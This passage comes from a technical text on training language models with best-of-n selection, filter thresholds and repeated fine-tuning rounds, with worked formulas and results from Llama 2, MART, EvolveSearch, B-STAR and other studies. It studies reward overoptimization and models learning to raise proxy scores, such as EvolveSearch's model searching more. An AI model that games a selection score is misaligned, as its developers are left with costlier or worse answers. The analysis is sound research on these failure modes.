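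A better ranking model reduces amplification, as Skywork did, but leaves contamination unchanged. It can't help when only unsafe answers pass the filter. Good results with 256 candidates don't guarantee good results with 10,000, because the winner of the larger set comes from a part of the score range that the smaller test rarely reached. Ranking by a Lagrangian score, which subtracts a penalty for estimated harm, could rank false acceptances lower, but only if the harm model detects unsafe answers that the filter missed.

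To compare ranking models, a developer can have people label the accepted answers that each model scores highest. A random sample of accepted answers measures contamination but gives little information about amplification. The winner among 1,000 accepted answers usually comes from the top few tenths of a percent, and a random sample of 200 may contain no answers that rank so high.

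## Fine-tuning on the selected answers

A filter can block every failing answer during best-of-n, but a model trained on the selected answers only tends to write passing ones and can still write failing ones. Selection also changes which prompts the model learns from, because prompts with no accepted answer are left out of the training data.

### What the supervised loss fits

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the average of −ln π_θ(y) over the training answers, where π_θ is the model in training. If the selection procedure returns answers with distribution π_sel, the average over a large training set is

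−Σ π_sel(y) · ln π_θ(y) = KL(π_sel ‖ π_θ) + a term that does not depend on π_θ.

The loss is therefore lowest when single answers from the trained model have the same distribution as the selected ones. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Here the teacher is the whole selection procedure. A student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) explains, but only if those probabilities are available. Best-of-n chooses among finished answers and does not provide them, so the student has to learn from samples, each of which takes n generations to produce.

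The KL divergence is taken in the direction that averages over selected answers, so rejected answers affect the loss only by taking probability away from selected ones. Suppose a filter removes every answer of some harmful kind, but the trained model still writes such answers 1% of the time and otherwise matches the selected distribution exactly. Its loss is only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats per answer, above the minimum, so training puts little pressure on the model to stop writing them. The share of harmful answers may be higher on prompts unlike those in the training data.

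A developer who needs the rule to hold can keep the filter in place after training. This takes little extra compute once the model has learned to follow the rule most of the time. If 99% of answers pass, the system generates about 1.01 samples on average for each answer it returns.

### How selection changes the mix of prompts

Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with an acceptance probability of 0.5 per candidate, and half are hard, with an acceptance probability of 0.05. With 16 candidates, the probability of getting at least one accepted answer is 1 − 0.5¹⁶, or 99.998%, for an easy prompt and 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, for a hard one. If the developer keeps one accepted answer per prompt, hard prompts make up 0.56/(0.56 + 1.00) = 36% of the training data instead of half.

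| Candidates per prompt | Hard prompts with an accepted answer | Hard share, one answer kept per prompt | Hard share, all accepted answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| 4 | 19% | 17% | 9% |
| 16 | 56% | 36% | 9% |
| 64 | 96% | 49% | 9% |

Larger pools restore the balance between easy and hard prompts only if the developer limits how many accepted answers it keeps per prompt. Otherwise the easy prompts supply ten times as many accepted answers as the hard ones at any pool size. A filter also tends to make the most mistakes on the hard prompts that remain.

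Some methods drop hard prompts deliberately. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), a method for training models that control robots, samples several answers to each prompt and calls the prompt easy if all are correct, hard if none are, and uncertain otherwise. It trains on the uncertain prompts and a limited share of the easy ones, on the grounds that tasks far beyond the model's ability would do more harm than good early in training. That reasoning is weaker for safety, because a prompt that rarely gets an acceptable answer may be the one the developer most wants to fix.

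### The best answer per prompt, or one threshold for all

Taking the best answer to every prompt preserves the mix of prompts but lets in bad answers. In the example with 16 candidates, 44% of hard prompts would contribute an answer that fails the filter, and these answers would make up 22% of the training data. A single threshold across all prompts keeps out bad answers, but easy prompts dominate the training data. If the threshold applies to a Bradley-Terry score, the mix also depends on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

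Some developers combine filtering with ranking. *RubricHub* (2026) scores each answer by the weighted criteria it meets, drops answers below a threshold, and trains on the highest-scoring answer left. Because it uses the same score for both steps, the threshold removes prompts whose answers all score too low but doesn't change which answer is chosen for the rest.

Developers can also keep the first answer that passes, which amounts to a random draw from the passing answers. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) did this for a recommender system that reasons before reordering a list of items. The model sampled eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts, and the developers kept the first response to each prompt, if any, that had a valid format and moved the correct item to the top. After training on these responses, no version of the 1.7-billion-parameter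 model beat the starting model on the development data. A correct answer can still contain poor reasoning, and the developers had no ranking score to help them select better explanations.

### Llama 2's rounds

Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in several rounds during 2023. As new human comparisons arrived, Meta trained better reward models and collected more prompts. *Llama 2* explains that in each round, Meta sampled answers from the newest chat model and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. For the later versions, Meta then applied proximal policy optimization.

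Up to the third version, each round used only samples from the round before. Scores kept improving, but the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training data, which it says largely fixed the problem, though it gives no figures. A skill that barely affects the reward model's scores can weaken if the training data contain only the latest model's answers, and including older samples preserves some of it.

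Meta sampled only from its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on those answers. A stronger model finds good answers to more of the hard prompts, so fewer prompts are dropped. But the KL formulas for best-of-n measure the distance from the 70-billion-parameter model, and the distance from the smaller model's own distribution could be much larger. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) argues for training on answers close to what the model would already write, because a small set of unfamiliar answers can distort what it learned in pretraining. Meta left the effect of its choice to future work, so *Llama 2* doesn't show whether the smaller models would have done better on their own samples.

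### MART's two thresholds

Because *MART* sets a threshold for helpfulness as well as safety, it rejects some safe answers. In one example, the model called the premise of an adversarial request a harmful stereotype and declined to help. *MART* rejected this answer because it scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness. In another example, the model answered a question about avoiding taxes by warning that evasion is illegal and then suggesting questions to ask an accountant about legal savings. *MART* accepted this answer, which also scored 0.91 for safety but 0.85 for helpfulness.

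This selection teaches the model to offer a safe alternative where one exists. But if a short refusal is the best possible answer, the helpfulness threshold may remove the prompt from the data.

With two thresholds, the developers sometimes accepted too few answers. Lowering the thresholds could have reduced the quality of the data, so they changed how they sampled. In the first round, when few answers were safe, they added a safety instruction before each prompt and applied the same thresholds to the resulting answers. They stopped this in later rounds because it no longer helped much and could make a better model overly cautious. In the last round, they sampled several answers per prompt at different temperatures, and if more than one passed, they chose among them at random.

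After four rounds, the rate of unsafe answers had fallen by up to 84.7%, and helpfulness on ordinary prompts was stable. At least 15% of the original rate remained, although every answer selected for training had passed the safety threshold. Errors in the safety score may explain part of this, but we would expect some unsafe answers even with an accurate score, because fine-tuning makes safe answers more likely but doesn't reject unsafe ones as the filter did.

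### EvolveSearch's preference for more searching

Selection can also follow reinforcement learning. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes pipelines in which developers sample many answers once reinforcement learning has stabilized, then filter them for correctness, clarity and other qualities. They mix the accepted answers with other data, often about 800,000 examples in total, to broaden the model's general abilities while preserving its reasoning skill.

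Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveSearch*, alternate the two methods to train a model that answers questions by searching the web. In each round, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 8,000 questions during reinforcement learning. The developers then select attempts for fine-tuning as follows:

1. Keep attempts with a reward of at least 0.7.
2. For each question, keep the attempt with the most searches.
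3. Pool these with attempts from earlier rounds and keep the 2,000 with the most searches.

The reward gives half a point for the correct format and half for a correct answer, and nothing if the format is wrong. It can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the threshold of 0.7 keeps only answers that are correct and properly formatted. The ranking score is the number of searches, which doesn't measure quality. But questions that need many searches are probably harder, so the third step may counteract the usual shift toward easy prompts.

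By the third round, the model answered 76.2% of questions correctly on benchmarks similar to its training data and 53.7% on others. A model trained with reinforcement learning alone on the same questions reached 73.8% and 53.2%. When Zhang and colleagues tested the selection rules separately, each one improved the results. In another test, they dropped the preference for more searches and increased the training examples from 4,000 to 16,000, with no clear gain.

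The model also searched more often with each round. Training on the attempts with the most searches should have this effect, although reinforcement learning between the rounds could have contributed. Ranking attempts by a score can teach the model to raise that score, even when the score was meant only to pick useful examples. Here, the extra searches make every answer slower and more expensive.

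### Experiments that vary the threshold

In *Improving Tool Retrieval by Leveraging Large Language Models for Query Generation*, Kachuee, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write search queries that find the right software tools for a request. The model wrote 24 draft queries for each request. The reward, at most 1, measured how near the top of the search results the right tools appeared. They kept the best draft if its reward was at least 0.05. They then changed one setting at a time and measured how many of the relevant tools appeared in the top five results.

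| Change | Familiar tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum reward | −0.06 points | −0.05 points |
| Minimum raised to 0.3 | −0.50 points | −0.01 points |
| Two best drafts kept instead of one | −0.29 points | −1.43 points |

Most of these differences could easily be noise, given 1,776 test requests for familiar tools and 4,451 for new ones. The threshold seems to have had little effect, probably because the best of 24 drafts usually scored above it. Adding the second-best draft had the largest effect.

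*B-STAR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies a threshold to the sum of two scores. The model trained over nine rounds on its own solutions to mathematics problems. Each solution received one point for a correct final answer, plus a score between −1 and 1 for its weakest step. With a threshold of 0, almost every correct solution passes, but so does a wrong solution whose steps all score well.

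Their method resets the temperature and the threshold before each round. To do so, it tries different settings on 600 problems and gives each problem the score

min(c/6, 1) · c/s,

where s is the number of solutions selected and c is the number of different correct ones among them. Two correct solutions and no wrong ones score 0.33, while 64 solutions of which 16 are correct score 0.25. The first factor stops growing at six correct solutions, so that easy problems can't dominate. The method then uses the settings with the highest average score.

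| Settings | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, threshold 0 throughout | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| Temperature 1.1, threshold −0.1 throughout | 40.4% | 18.2% |
| Only the threshold adjusted | 49.1% | 24.6% |
| Only the temperature adjusted | 53.1% | 25.0% |
| Both adjusted | 53.8% | 27.8% |

The second row uses the full method's final settings, which gave the worst results when used from the start. The full method began with a temperature of 0.5, which suits a weak model that needs to produce some correct solutions, and raised it to about 1.1 as its solutions became less varied. It changed the threshold only once, from 0 to −0.1. On GSM8K, adjusting the temperature helped more than adjusting the threshold. The first two rows differ by only 0.1 in each setting, so the large gap between their results suggests that such results are very sensitive to the settings or vary a lot between runs.

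Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026) report the least favorable result for thresholds in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*. They generated 357,300 images, each with written reasoning, from about 3,500 prompts, and had another model score how well each image matched its prompt. They compared training on only the 204,181 images (57.1%) that scored at least 0.5 with training on all of them and multiplying each one's loss by e^(5z), where z is the number of standard deviations its score lies above the average.

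| Training data | Requested objects correct (GenEval) | Text rendering (OneIG-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.78 | 0.020 |
| All samples, equal weight | 0.79 | 0.010 |
| Samples scoring at least 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.009 |
| All samples, text loss weighted | 0.79 | 0.057 |
| All samples, text and image losses weighted | 0.83 | 0.189 |

Weighting both losses beat filtering by a threshold on every measure that Chen and colleagues report, and the filtering was no better than training on everything. They conclude that the gains come from how training uses the reward, not from filtering alone.

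However, the threshold was also weak. It made each accepted sample 1/0.571 = 1.75 times as influential as before, while the weights, which averaged 73.9 with a maximum of 262, made the best samples about 3.5 times as influential. A threshold that kept only the top 28% would have matched that. On a separate set of images from the same model, a threshold of 0.5 also let through more than half of the incorrect ones. Finally, the weights made the image loss larger overall, which could account for some of the advantage in the last row. A stricter threshold, or the best few of the 100 samples per prompt, would have been a fairer test.

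### What repeated rounds do

Suppose training reproduces the selected distribution perfectly, and the developer then repeats best-of-n with the same score. After one round, the chance that an answer ranks below u on the original scale is uⁿ. After a second round it is (uⁿ)ⁿ, the same as for a single round with n² candidates. So k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-nᵏ, and the KL divergence from the first model is given by the earlier formula with nᵏ in place of n. The last column of the table uses the earlier example in which one answer in 1,000 is flawed, passes the filter and outranks every sound answer.

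| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent pool | KL from the first model (nats) | Flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 256 | 4.55 | 23% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 7.32 | 98% |

Three rounds use only 48 samples per prompt but select as strongly as a pool of 4,096. A developer who measures the KL divergence only from the previous round's model would see 1.84 nats each time and could miss how far the model has moved overall. Repeated rounds also speed up overoptimization. In the earlier example of a score that misjudges the top 5% of answers, average true quality would fall from 0.63 after one round to 0.07 after two.

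If the model learned to pass a filter perfectly, by contrast, the acceptance probability would rise from p to 1, and applying the same filter again would change nothing. The distance from the first model would stay at ln(1/p), however many rounds followed. When a filter and a ranking are used together, only the ranking's contribution keeps growing. At n = 16 and p = 0.25, the filter accounts for 1.39 nats in the first round and the ranking for 0.50. After a second round, the filter still accounts for 1.39 nats, but the ranking accounts for 3.17. The protection that a strict filter gives against an unreliable ranking score therefore disappears after one round, unless the developer raises the threshold or reduces n.

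Fine-tuning also trains the model on the filter's errors. Wrongly accepted answers make the model more likely to produce similar ones, and the same filter won't catch those after training.

Real models change more slowly than this calculation suggests, because they imitate the selected answers imperfectly and their answers become less varied. Zeng and colleagues note that earlier methods of this kind stopped improving after three to five rounds. In their own experiments, variety fell sharply when they selected answers only by whether the final answer was correct, and fell less when they also used the score for individual steps. Continuing from the previous round's model instead of restarting from the original one made little difference to accuracy. Restarting doesn't prevent the drift if the training answers come from the latest model.

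More rounds can also improve results on familiar tasks while worsening them on new ones. In the tool-search experiment, results for familiar tools kept improving, but those for new tools peaked after five rounds and then declined. Kachuee and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting.

Updating the reward model between rounds can correct some of its errors. Meta collected comparisons on answers from its newest models, so each new reward model learned from the kinds of answers it would score. Meta also checked its progress with a second reward model trained on public data, and saw no sign that scores were rising while quality fell.

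Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, correct the reward model before using it for selection. They repeatedly run best-of-n and train the reward model to lower the scores of the selected answers relative to reference answers, while still fitting the human comparisons. An answer then keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it. On a summarization task, the share of selected summaries that beat a human-written one rose from 32.0% to 39.2%.

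### Replacing best-of-n, or training for it

The survey *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of fine-tuning on best-of-n answers can make the model at most as good as best-of-n with the original model.

The developer could also keep using best-of-n with the trained model, but a model that gives better single answers isn't always a better source of candidates. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 50% of the set and the second solves 20% on average. With 16 attempts and a score that always identifies a correct answer when there is one, the second solves about 97% and the first still solves 50%.

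Zeng and colleagues found a milder version of this. After ordinary supervised training, their model solved 17.0% of MATH problems with one attempt and 60.8% with at least one of 32 attempts. Repeated training on its own correct solutions raised the one-attempt rate to 23.0% but lowered the 32-attempt rate to 57.2%. When selection also used the score for individual steps, the rates were 23.2% and 62.6%, and with the adjusted settings they were 27.8% and 67.2%.

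Inference-aware fine-tuning, which *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* also covers, trains the model for use with best-of-n. Given good example answers, it raises the probability that best-of-n will return them, rather than the probability that the model will write them on its first attempt. Picking the highest-scoring of n samples isn't a smooth operation, so training can't adjust the model through it directly. The method therefore treats the result of best-of-n as a reweighted version of the model's own distribution, which does change smoothly with the model. The model can then keep several approaches to a problem, because the score is used to choose among the answers, but the method still depends on the score being right.
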